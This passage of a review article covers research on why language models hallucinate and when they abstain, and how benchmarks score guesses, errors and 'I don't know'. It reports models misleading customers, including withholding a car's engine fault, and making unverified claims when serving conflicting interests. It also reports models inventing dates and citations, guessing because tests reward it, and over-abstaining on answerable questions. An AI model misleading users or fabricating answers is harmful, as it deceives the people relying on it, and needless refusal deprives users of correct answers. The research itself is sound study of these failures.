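Liang and colleagues also built a benchmark, *BullshitEval*, with 2,400 scenarios for 100 kinds of AI assistant. In one, the assistant is trying to sell a used car whose engine misfires. In part of the benchmark, they tested honesty separately from accuracy by asking the model whether it believed a damaging fact from the scenario, then having a judge check whether its reply to the customer disclosed that fact. GPT-4o-mini had a Bullshit Index of 0.952 and GPT-4o had 0.987, both close to the maximum.

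These scores are hard to interpret. The correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, would give indices of 0.52 and 0.87, which don't match the scores, so each correlation has probably lost a zero after the decimal point. More seriously, this test used only scenarios with bad news that the assistant should disclose. A perfectly honest model would disclose it every time, so its answers would never vary and its index would be undefined or 1, the worst possible score. The index also treats failing to mention a fault and denying it as the same claim of "false", although they are different.

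In the rest of the benchmark, a language model labels replies for paltering, unverified claims and other misleading language, without considering what the assistant believes. When the prompt asked the assistant to serve both the customer and a company with conflicting interests, unverified claims rose by about 26 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini and 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. People agreed only slightly with one another about which replies were misleading, but the labelling model matched the majority on unverified claims 90% of the time, so the increase is probably real. It doesn't show whether the models believed what they wrote. Testing that with the index would require a mix of sound and faulty cars, so that an honest assistant would have a reason to give different answers.

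## Why models answer when they could say they do not know

A model invents a birthday when it does not know the right date and answers anyway. The gap in its knowledge comes from the text it learned from. Its failure to say that it does not know has more to do with later training and with how it processes the question internally.

### Why a trained model has gaps

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, fits a model to a very large collection of text. That text contains errors, which the model can repeat. But *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) proves that a pretrained model will usually generate some falsehoods even if all its training text is true.

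Their proof compares writing statements with the easier task of judging them. Imagine a pile of birthday statements, half of them taken from the true training text and half of them random errors. We sort the pile with the model itself, calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above one divided by the number of possible errors. A model that sorts badly will also write badly, because any false statement above the threshold is one it is fairly likely to produce. In symbols,

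$$\text{err} \ge 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here err is the share of the model's output that is false, and err with the subscript "iiv" (for "is it valid") is the share of the pile that the model missorts. V and E are the sets of valid and false statements. The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. If 70% of the model's output lies above the threshold but only 60% of the training text does, δ is 0.1. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because when the two shares differ, rescaling the model's probabilities would improve its fit to the training text.

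Since birthdays follow no pattern, nothing in training depends on those of people the model never read about, and we may as well imagine that someone draws those dates at random after training ends. For these people the model sorts no better than a coin toss. What remains is to estimate how often such people will come up, and for this Kalai and colleagues adapt a method due to Alan Turing. If a fifth of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species she has seen only once, the chance that her next sighting is of a new species is also about a fifth. Likewise, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once, called the singleton rate (sr), estimates how often the model will face a fact it has never seen. With a probability of at least 99%,

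$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where N is the number of training examples and E with the subscript c is the set of wrong answers to question c.

Suppose a model learns from 100 million examples, each asking for someone's birthday and giving either the date or "I don't know". In 20 million of them, the example gives a birthday that appears in no other example for that person, so the singleton rate is 0.2. Each birthday has 364 wrong answers, which makes the second term about 0.005, and the third term is about 0.015. If δ is zero, the model gets at least 18% of questions wrong. With only a million examples and the same singleton rate, the third term would grow to 0.12 and the bound would drop to about 8%. These are percentages of questions, not people, and each question counts as often as it occurs in the training text, so a question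 about someone as famous as Einstein counts many times.

The result assumes that the dates are random and independent, that each can be written in only one way, and that the training text contains no errors. Kalai and colleagues expect more falsehoods if the text has errors or the questions differ from those in training. The bound also doesn't explain some inventions, such as the references that models are notorious for making up. Published papers are usually mentioned in several places, so few of them should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be a poor way to store a list of titles.

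### What the bound says about abstaining

This theorem counts "I don't know" as a valid response, so the bound applies to models that abstain. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a perfectly calibrated model whose error rate is close to the bound. It recites the dates it has seen. For people whose dates it hasn't seen, it abstains at exactly the rate found in the training text and otherwise picks a date at random. In the example above, it would get at most about 20.1% of questions wrong.

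A model that recites the same dates but abstains on everyone else never errs. However, in about 20% of cases it writes "I don't know" where the training text would have given a date, so its δ is about 0.2, which cancels the bound. The theorem therefore allows a model to avoid error by abstaining more often than the text it imitates. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues call hallucination inevitable only for base models, which have had no training after pretraining. They point out that a database of questions and answers, combined with a calculator and set to reply "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

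"Calibration" here has little to do with stated confidence. A model that abstains whenever it is unsure could state its confidence with perfect accuracy and still have a large δ.

A comparison of two OpenAI models shows that models with nearly the same knowledge can differ widely in how often they decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues asked both models the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, first without saying how they would score the answers and then telling the models to guess if unsure.

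| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When told to guess, the two models got about equally few questions right. Without that instruction, GPT-5-mini abstained on most questions and the other model on almost none. GPT-5-mini also chose fairly well which questions to skip. It was right on 43% of the questions it answered without the instruction, and the instruction added roughly ten wrong answers for every right one.

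Tests that give no credit for abstaining encourage developers to build models that rarely abstain, such as o4-mini. Training on user satisfaction can also make models more likely to answer. These incentives don't explain what happens inside a model when it answers one question and declines another.

### Familiar names

Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to decline to answer by default. Whenever it is acting as an assistant, some of its internal features (patterns of activation with a recognisable meaning) push it towards saying that it can't answer. A familiar name such as Michael Jordan activates other features that suppress this refusal, so the model answers.

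This arrangement fails when the model recognises a name but lacks the requested fact. In one case, recognising a researcher's name switched off the refusal, and the model named a paper the researcher had not written. A model could invent a scientist's date of birth in the same way if her name appeared on thousands of web pages but her date of birth appeared on none.

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had earlier found similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, songs and cities, and counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features responded almost exclusively to known entities, and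 others to unknown ones. One of the unknown-entity features responded to a film called "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine", neither of which exists.

The researchers next changed the strength of these features while the chatbot version of the model answered 100 questions about unknown entities. Strengthening the "unknown" feature made the smallest model decline nearly every time. Strengthening the "known" feature reduced refusals only slightly on average, but it could make the model invent an answer. The model normally declined to answer when asked about Wilson Brown, a basketball player who doesn't exist, but it made something up when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

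These changes to the model's activations were about twice as large as the activations themselves, so they may exaggerate what the features do in ordinary use. The researchers got better evidence by editing the model's weights so that no component could activate the "unknown" feature, after which the model declined to answer far less often. The effects were weaker in the larger models.

Ferrando and colleagues found the features in the base model, which had not yet learned to decline to answer. Later training therefore seems to have linked refusals to an existing signal of familiarity.

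### The commit-abstain margin

Many questions are unanswerable for reasons other than an unfamiliar name. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied three kinds: open questions with no definite answer, questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer, and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing. They tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks, which also included answerable questions.

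Just before a model writes its first token, it has a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. Nguyen and colleagues collected the tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Insufficient evidence", into a set A and put all other tokens in a set C. The commit-abstain margin for a question x is the difference between the highest score in each set:

$$\Delta(x) = \max_{t \in C} z_t(x) - \max_{t \in A} z_t(x)$$

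A positive margin means that the model's top answering token is more likely than its top abstaining token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as likely. In 97.6% of cases, the sign of the margin matched what the models went on to write.

The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with a mean AUROC of 0.81, but it was still positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions. That share ranged from 11% for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to 41% for the smallest Gemma model.

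The models leaned towards abstaining on about 32% of the answerable questions, so a general bias towards answering does not explain their inventions well. Requiring a higher margin before answering would have prevented some inventions but withheld an even larger number of good answers.

### Finding the components

A model's final activations are a sum of contributions from its attention heads and from its MLP sublayers, which process each token's activations separately. Nguyen and colleagues gave each of these components an adjustable gate that could scale its output down to zero. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then continued training twice, once with pressure to open every gate and once with pressure to close every gate.

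The gates of unimportant components opened or closed as the pressure pushed them. If a gate stayed open under pressure to close, the researchers called its component commitment-promoting. If it stayed closed under pressure to open, they called the component abstention-promoting. Between 2% and 12% of each model's components fell into one of these two groups, which the paper together calls the commit-abstain circuit.

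The commitment-promoting components tended to come earlier. About two-thirds of the way through the layers, more than twice as many of them had appeared as abstention-promoting ones. The contributions favoured answering until about 80% of the way through, even on questions where the model ended up correctly abstaining. On those questions they then swung sharply towards abstention, while on the questions the model wrongly answered they favoured answering even more strongly for a while. The push towards abstention came late even when the model correctly abstained, so lateness alone can't explain the wrong answers, and the late push has to be strong enough to stop the model from answering.

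The researchers multiplied the components' outputs to test how strongly the components affect whether a model answers. Amplifying the commitment-promoting components tenfold almost eliminated wrongful abstentions, but the models still answered many unanswerable questions when the abstention-promoting components were amplified a thousandfold. Amplifying the abstention-promoting components by up to three times cut wrongful answers from 30% to 20% and raised wrongful abstentions from 32% to 42%. This made the models more cautious but no better at telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

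The names of the two groups are also somewhat misleading. A component that pushed towards abstention only on unanswerable questions would help the gates work as intended, so its gate would stay open and the method would label it commitment-promoting. This probably explains a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting components, 32% of decisions flipped from abstaining to answering and only 3% flipped the other way. The margin also became much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. Some of the most useful abstention signals may therefore be in the commitment-promoting group. If so, "late and too weak" is a less complete account than it first appears.

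The components contain more information than the margin uses. A small classifier trained on their separate contributions chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the margin. It also beat the margin by an average of about 7 percentage points on two sets of questions it had not trained on. Most of the gain on the original questions came from fewer wrongful abstentions, which fell from 32% to 13%. If the tests had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the reported figures imply, the classifier still answered about a quarter of the unanswerable ones.

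Luo, He and colleagues (2026) found a similar unused signal with a simpler method in *You Only Pass Once*. They averaged a model's activations over contexts that contained the answer and subtracted the average over contexts that did not. The difference gave them a direction, and they had the system abstain when new activations scored low along it. A separate adjustment that made the model's answers more accurate also disturbed this signal, so improving a model's answers can interfere with deciding when it should abstain.

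### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also try to train models directly on when to answer and when to abstain. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning with fixed rewards instead of human ratings. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer −1, and "I don't know" an amount r that the researchers varied. If a model has a probability p of being right, answering earns 2p − 1 on average, so abstaining earns more when p is below (1 + r)/2. With r at 0.3, that threshold is 65%.

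Two small models were trained on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The starting figures are for models that could already choose "I don't know".

| Model | Reward for abstaining | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B | Before training | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0 | 55.7% | 27.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | Before training | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
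| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 46.4% | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 15.0% | 6.0% | 78.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a reward of 0.3, Qwen gave 17 percentage points fewer wrong answers and also 17 points fewer right ones. Abstaining at random would have lost about 2.4 right answers for each wrong one avoided, so Qwen did better than chance, but the loss was still large. At a reward of 0, the right answers fell and the wrong ones barely changed. Granite went from rarely abstaining to never answering over a small range of rewards. The test sets had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but Granite's shift is large enough to be clear.

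On open-ended mathematics problems, the same training failed for a different reason. Granite had abstained on only 0.03% of them beforehand, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward, and the trained model never abstained. To produce more abstentions, Jha and colleagues first trained the model on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know". It then abstained on 39% of problems. Wrong answers fell to 26%, from 34% with reinforcement learning alone, but correct answers also fell, from 66% to 35%.

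*KARL* (2026), which proposes its own method, reports the same trade-off in earlier work, where rewards for abstention reduced hallucination but made models decline too often and lowered their accuracy. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) tries to prevent this in models that search for information by setting the reward for abstaining separately for each question. The base reward is 0.2 if the model's adjusted chance of success is 80%, and 0.9 if the chance is 10%. A further penalty discourages constant refusal.

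The answering model may not need this training, since a separate program could hide its answer whenever a calibrated confidence score is too low. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) compares the two approaches using Qwen3-14B, including on confidence thresholds and datasets that the training did not cover. These tests are sensible because a model could learn to abstain on one dataset's hard questions without learning to recognise when it does not know an answer.

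### Control and knowledge

Nguyen and colleagues describe hallucination as a failure of control rather than knowledge. In their view, the model has signals that a question is unanswerable but fails to act on them. Results from GPT-5-mini give this view some support, because its wrong answers multiplied when an instruction changed how readily it guessed without changing its knowledge.

However, "not of knowledge" goes too far for the birthday case, because with better control the model would answer "I don't know" instead of inventing a date, but it still couldn't give the right one.

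The evidence that models ignore a signal is also weaker for single questions than for large groups. An AUROC above 0.5 shows that the margin carries some information about which questions are unanswerable, but not that the model registered any particular question as unanswerable and answered anyway. On the 27% of questions that models leaned towards answering, the margin itself favoured the wrong choice. A classifier trained on labelled examples may find more information in the activations, but the model may have had no comparable way to use it.

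The mechanism that controls whether a model answers may not be separate from the one that recalls facts. Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the "unknown" feature triggered refusals and also made the attention heads that fetch facts about an entity attend less to that entity, even when it was well known. Wrongly activating this feature could therefore impair recall as well as cause a needless refusal.

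Nguyen and colleagues say that they do not address wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when an obscure chemist was born. This is the main limit, because a missing document or an unsettled scientific question can leave signs in the prompt, and a model might learn to respond to those signs without any information about its own knowledge. Qwen3-1.7B seems to have done this with questions about recent events.

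Two other studies come closer to that case. Ferrando and colleagues used answerable questions about real entities and found a feature that was active before the answer began and predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and warned that some might have no correct option, although every question had one. It argues that models' own confidence drives whether they abstain, and checks this against other explanations, such as the topic of the question and how much related text a search turns up.

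If low confidence is what makes a model abstain, it will usually still give a wrong answer, such as the date 3 July copied from a web page, when its confidence is high. Strengthening the abstention signals enough to prevent this error would probably also block many correct answers, so the model needs a better source for the date.

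## How tests score wrong answers and admissions of ignorance

If a developer trains a model to write "I don't know" instead of guessing birthdays, the model's accuracy falls slightly because it loses a few lucky guesses, but its share of wrong answers falls much more. Whether the training looks like progress depends on which figure the developer reports, and more than one figure is called the "hallucination rate".

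### Wrong answers as a share of what?

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model gets right. To describe the errors, a tester can divide the number of wrong answers by the number of questions, or only by the number that the model attempted. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, instead divides by the number of questions that the model did not get right. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, give the formula for this hallucination rate, called the AA rate below, as

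$$\text{AA rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

Here i is the number of incorrect answers, a is the number of abstentions, and p is the number of partly correct answers, such as "25" when the right answer is 24.8. The table shows how three imaginary models would score on 100 questions if none of their answers were partly correct.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 50 | 50 | 90 |
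| Wrong | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 40 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 50% | 50% | 90% |
| Wrong, out of all questions | 50% | 10% | 8% |
| Wrong, out of questions attempted | 50% | 17% | 8% |
| AA rate | 100% | 20% | 80% |

Model C makes the fewest errors, but its AA rate is four times Model B's. It got all but ten questions right, and it gave wrong answers to eight of those ten. C is less likely to mislead a user who asks a random question, but B is more likely to admit when it doesn't have the answer.

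The AA rate can get worse when a model learns something. If C learned the answers to the two questions on which it now abstains, it would have 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones, and its AA rate would rise to 100%, the same as A's.

Mixing up these figures causes confusion. In OpenAI's plain-language post on hallucination, Kalai and colleagues use "rate of hallucination" for the share of all questions that a model gets wrong, which was 75% for o4-mini and 26% for gpt-5-thinking-mini. Under the AA formula, the same results would be 99% and 33%. A newsletter article, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, describes the AA rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, but it gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a rate of 88%, which can't both be shares of the same total. If the 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not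 get right, it answered about 40% of all questions wrongly.

Some hallucination rates are published with too little information to interpret them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. OpenAI said most evaluations vary by a few percentage points and that it had made fixes to give its best estimates. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the accompanying technical document barely described the test and omitted even the number of questions.

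### Current results on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience tests models on exact facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. One question is about the heating value of coal coke. The test is closed-book, and its instructions tell the model to answer only if it is confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another language model grades the answers. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100.

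Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference means that it answered about 12% of the questions wrong. Its AA rate, the share of wrong answers among the 21% of questions it didn't get right, is therefore roughly 57%. Fable 5.2 knows many of the answers, but when it doesn't know one, it still gives a wrong answer more often than not.

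Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest AA rates, at 4% each. When they don't get a question right, they almost always abstain or give a partly correct answer. They therefore give wrong answers to at most about 4% of all questions, compared with 12% for Fable 5.2. However, neither is among the top three for net score. Since so few errors pull their scores down, they must have got at most about two-thirds of the questions right.

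That accuracy may understate what the Gemini models know, because a model that abstains when it is unsure will sometimes withhold a right answer. GPT-5-mini, for example, got more SimpleQA questions right when told to guess. A low AA rate also doesn't show that a model knows much, since a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion weights, ranks third with a rate of 8%.

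The best net scores on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* have risen quickly. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that the top model, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored just 4.8, and that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth out of 36. In the spring 2026 results, GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%, but a net score of only 20, which means it answered about 37% of the questions wrongly. Fable 5.2 scored 67 on version 1.1, released in October 2026, even though that version dropped questions that had become too easy.

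The net score avoids the odd behaviour of the AA rate, since it always rises when a model replaces an abstention with a right answer. But Artificial Analysis doesn't use the net score in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% in that ranking and one minus the AA rate a weight of 5%. On these weights, Model C gets 9 points for accuracy and 1 for its AA rate. If it correctly answered the two questions on which it abstains, it would get 9.2 points for accuracy and none for its AA rate, so its total for the two would fall from 10 to 9.2.

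### Putting a price on wrong answers

If a test counts only right answers, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so a guess can't lower the score and might raise it. Kalai and colleagues point out that access to a search engine doesn't remove this incentive, because a model still gains by guessing whenever its search fails.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. On SWE-bench, a test of software repair, a faulty fix scores the same as an admission of uncertainty. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a scale of 1 to 10, but even there "I don't know" might get a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer containing hallucinations might get a 5 or 6.

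A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the tester chooses. If a model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above t. A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1 point, 75% requires 3, and 90% requires 9. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues mistakenly gives the penalty for 75% as 2, which would put the threshold at two-thirds.) A model that is 60% sure of a birthday would, on average, gain 0.2 points by answering at the 50% threshold and lose 0.6 at the 75% threshold.

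The AA-Omniscience net score subtracts one point for each error, so answering raises a model's expected score only if the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. The same penalty would reverse the accuracy ranking of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. When the models were not told to guess, o4-mini had the higher accuracy, but its net score would be −56 and GPT-5-mini's would be −5.

No single confidence threshold suits every question. A made-up expansion of an acronym usually does little harm, but an invented weight limit for a lift could injure someone. If a test penalizes wrong answers without announcing the penalty, a model lacks the information to determine whether a 60% chance of being right is high enough to justify answering.

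### Stating the penalty in the question

In their 2026 paper in *Nature*, Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", in which each question comes with its scoring rule. Many exams already work this way, including India's engineering entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT. Students who know they will lose marks for a wrong answer can decide when to leave a question blank. The researchers want existing benchmarks to adopt such rules, because separate hallucination tests have little influence while the main leaderboards still reward guessing.

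To see how a scoring rule affects developers' choices, the researchers tested a simple way of reducing errors. A model answered each SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. In the open-rubric condition, the prompt offered partial credit for abstaining, which creates the same incentives as a penalty for errors. For example, half a point for "I don't know" and nothing for an error again makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 50%. The table converts these scores to the penalty scale. Each cell shows the average score per question, first without the agreement check and then with it.

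| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | Rule stated: no penalty | Rule stated: equivalent to losing 1 point per error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

Every model scored lower with the check when judged on accuracy alone, so a developer trying to rank high on a leaderboard would drop it. With an open rubric, the check improved every score. But the gains in the no-penalty column come from a different procedure. The rule there was never to abstain, so the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead. Those gains therefore don't show that models can abstain without losing accuracy.

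The check also raised scores when the researchers took off a point per error without telling the models. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28, and the other three models' scores rose too. The open rubric also lets the model adapt. Without the check, stating the rule raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but still answered far too often. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four had negative scores without the check, so each would have done better by abstaining on every question. This is a useful test of overconfidence because the models were told the penalty for a wrong answer.

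Kalai and colleagues acknowledge the objection that people rarely tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. A model might learn to be careful when a prompt mentions points but still guess when a patient asks about a drug. An open-rubric test can show that a model is able to control its guessing, but not that it does so by default. Tests without a stated rule are still needed, ideally with penalties that reflect the harm an error would do in each case. Scoring every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also gives no separate credit for a hedged answer.

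### A test made of questions a model should not answer

The Epistemic Honesty Quotient (EHQ), published in September 2026, tests models without telling them the penalty for an error. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) put together 3,000 questions that a model should have little or no basis for answering. A quarter are about people, places, works and other things the researchers made up. Another quarter are about events after the models' training ended, and a quarter are about obscure but true facts. The rest come with a short document in which the word "REDACTED" replaces the answer.

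A program sorts each reply into one of four groups: abstentions, hedged answers, unqualified right answers and unqualified wrong answers. The measure then combines three scores:

$$\text{EHQ} = 0.30\,E_1 + 0.45\,E_2 + 0.25\,E_3$$

E₁, the restraint score, is the share of replies that abstain or hedge. E₂ is the share that are not unqualified wrong answers. E₃ is one minus the calibration error of the unqualified answers, based on the confidence the model reports in a separate reply. The researchers leave abstentions out of E₃ because models reported confidence inconsistently when they abstained. The researchers had told models to report zero if they gave no answer, but some reported 95% or more, perhaps as their confidence that abstaining was right.

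The researchers analysed 14 models, all with reasoning turned off. These are five of the results:

| Model | Restraint (E₁) | Avoiding unqualified errors (E₂) | Calibration (E₃) | EHQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 5 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.31 |

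Claude 4.5 Haiku showed the most restraint in answering, but Claude 5 Sonnet came first because its confidence was much better calibrated when it did answer. GPT-5.4-mini answered most of the questions and got most of those answers wrong, yet its calibration was the second best of the 14 models. A user who asked for its stated confidence could learn something from it.

Rankings also depended on the type of question. Amazon's Nova Pro came tenth on made-up things and first on redacted documents, while Claude 4 Sonnet came first on made-up things and eleventh on redacted documents. Good results on fictitious institutes therefore don't show that a model will detect a missing figure, so a company that wants a model to summarise contracts should test it on documents with missing information.

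Şenol and colleagues checked whether models declined the redacted questions only because they decline often. They put the missing words back into 259 of the documents and asked again. The models answered 99.2% of these questions correctly, and in 95.8% of matched pairs they declined when the answer was missing and gave it when it was there. GPT-5.4-mini got all 259 right, so an inability to read the documents doesn't explain its low EHQ. The other three types of question had no such control, so a model that declined to describe a fictitious chemist might also have declined to describe a real one.

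The weights create a more serious problem. Leaving calibration aside, an abstention earns 0.75 under E₁ and E₂ combined, while an unqualified right answer earns only 0.45. This makes little difference for questions about fictitious people, which have no right answers. But the models gave unqualified right answers to about 24% of the questions on obscure facts, and each would have earned more credit as "I don't know". A model that abstained on 2,999 questions, then gave one right answer with full confidence, would have an almost perfect EHQ. The researchers say that users of the measure should also test models on questions the models ought to answer.

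The program that sorts the replies is another weak point. Two people labelled 560 of the replies independently and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.91. The program's kappa with the final human labels was only 0.41, and it was particularly poor at recognising hedges. It was better at separating replies that showed restraint from those that didn't, with a kappa of 0.67. On average, it underestimated restraint by 0.14, and the underestimate was about 0.12 smaller for Claude models than for the others.

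This favors the Claude models, which took the top four places, but it probably doesn't account for their lead. Even if E₁ and E₂ were both off by 0.12, the EHQ would shift by about 0.09, and the lowest Claude model led the next best model by 0.19. The same four models also ranked highest when the researchers used the human labels, though these covered only 40 replies per model.

### Different failures with the same score

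The birthday replies show which answers these scores can and can't tell apart. The correct date is 14 October. The EHQ column gives each reply's credit under E₁ and E₂ and excludes calibration.

| Reply | Accuracy | AA-Omniscience net score | EHQ credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "14 October", learned | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| "14 October", a lucky guess | 1 | 1 | 0.45 |
| "3 July", copied from a bad web page | 0 | −1 | 0 |
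| "3 July", invented | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "Perhaps 3 July, but I'm not sure" | 0 | −1 | 0.75 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

Every score treats the copied date and the invented date alike, although the first is, loosely, a mistaken belief and the second is an unsupported guess. If the model gives its invented date a 1% chance of being right, even a small penalty for errors should make it abstain, but if it gives the copied date a 95% chance, it will keep answering at any confidence threshold below 95%. A count of wrong answers doesn't show which of these problems a model has.

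The hedged reply gets the same score as an unhedged error on AA-Omniscience, and the same credit as an abstention in the EHQ. Neither score depends on whether "perhaps" matched the model's confidence. A model that is 70% sure of 3 July and one that picked the date at random could both write "perhaps", and a reader would want to know which one did. More precise wording can be awkward, though. Kalai and colleagues note that it would sound unnatural for a chatbot to tell someone that it is 1/365 certain of a birthday.

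## Detecting errors from a model's outputs

Benchmarks have answer keys, but someone who asks a chatbot for an obscure researcher's birthday usually has nothing to check the reply against. Several detectors try to find errors without an answer key, using the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, the model's own rating of it, the model's answers on other tries, or a second model's opinion. These are only indirect signs of error, so a detector can catch a wrong date only if the error also changes what it measures.

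### Token probability

Token probabilities are the signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model already calculates them as it writes. A model that never learned a date will tend to spread its probability over many dates, so whichever one it writes will have a low probability. But if it learned the wrong date from a web page, it may give that date a high probability, and a detector that looks for low probabilities will miss the error.

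The wording around a fact can also hide a model's uncertainty about it. Long answers have lower probabilities than short ones, so researchers often average the token probabilities. Suppose a model states a birthday in a ten-token sentence and gives the day a probability of 0.1, the month 0.3 and each of the other eight tokens 0.99. The date has a probability of only 0.03, but the average token probability (a geometric mean) is 0.70.

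Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, measured the entropy at each token, which is higher when a model spreads its probability more evenly over the possible next tokens. Entropy detected errors with an AUROC of 0.757 across four families of open models. It failed on invented citations, one of the best-known kinds of gap-filling, because their entropy was lower than that of real ones. Perhaps a model can build a fake reference from common surnames and stock phrases, while real titles often contain words that are hard to predict.

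Companies that provide token probabilities may still limit them. In *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026), Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues requested five candidates for each token from GPT-5.4 but got only one, so they couldn't see the alternatives.

### The model's own rating

A researcher can ask a model how confident it is, or use P(True), which gives the model a question and its answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and takes the probability of the token that stands for "true". Both methods can catch an answer that the model would reject when asked to check it. Both measures tend to be higher for answers that appear to be the model's own. In tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, the difference for P(True) was about 16 percentage points.

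Results vary widely on how well self-rating works. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 TriviaQA questions and got AUROCs of 0.956 and 0.937 from stated confidence. Mason and Anand got AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36, so their models tended to report more confidence when they were making things up.

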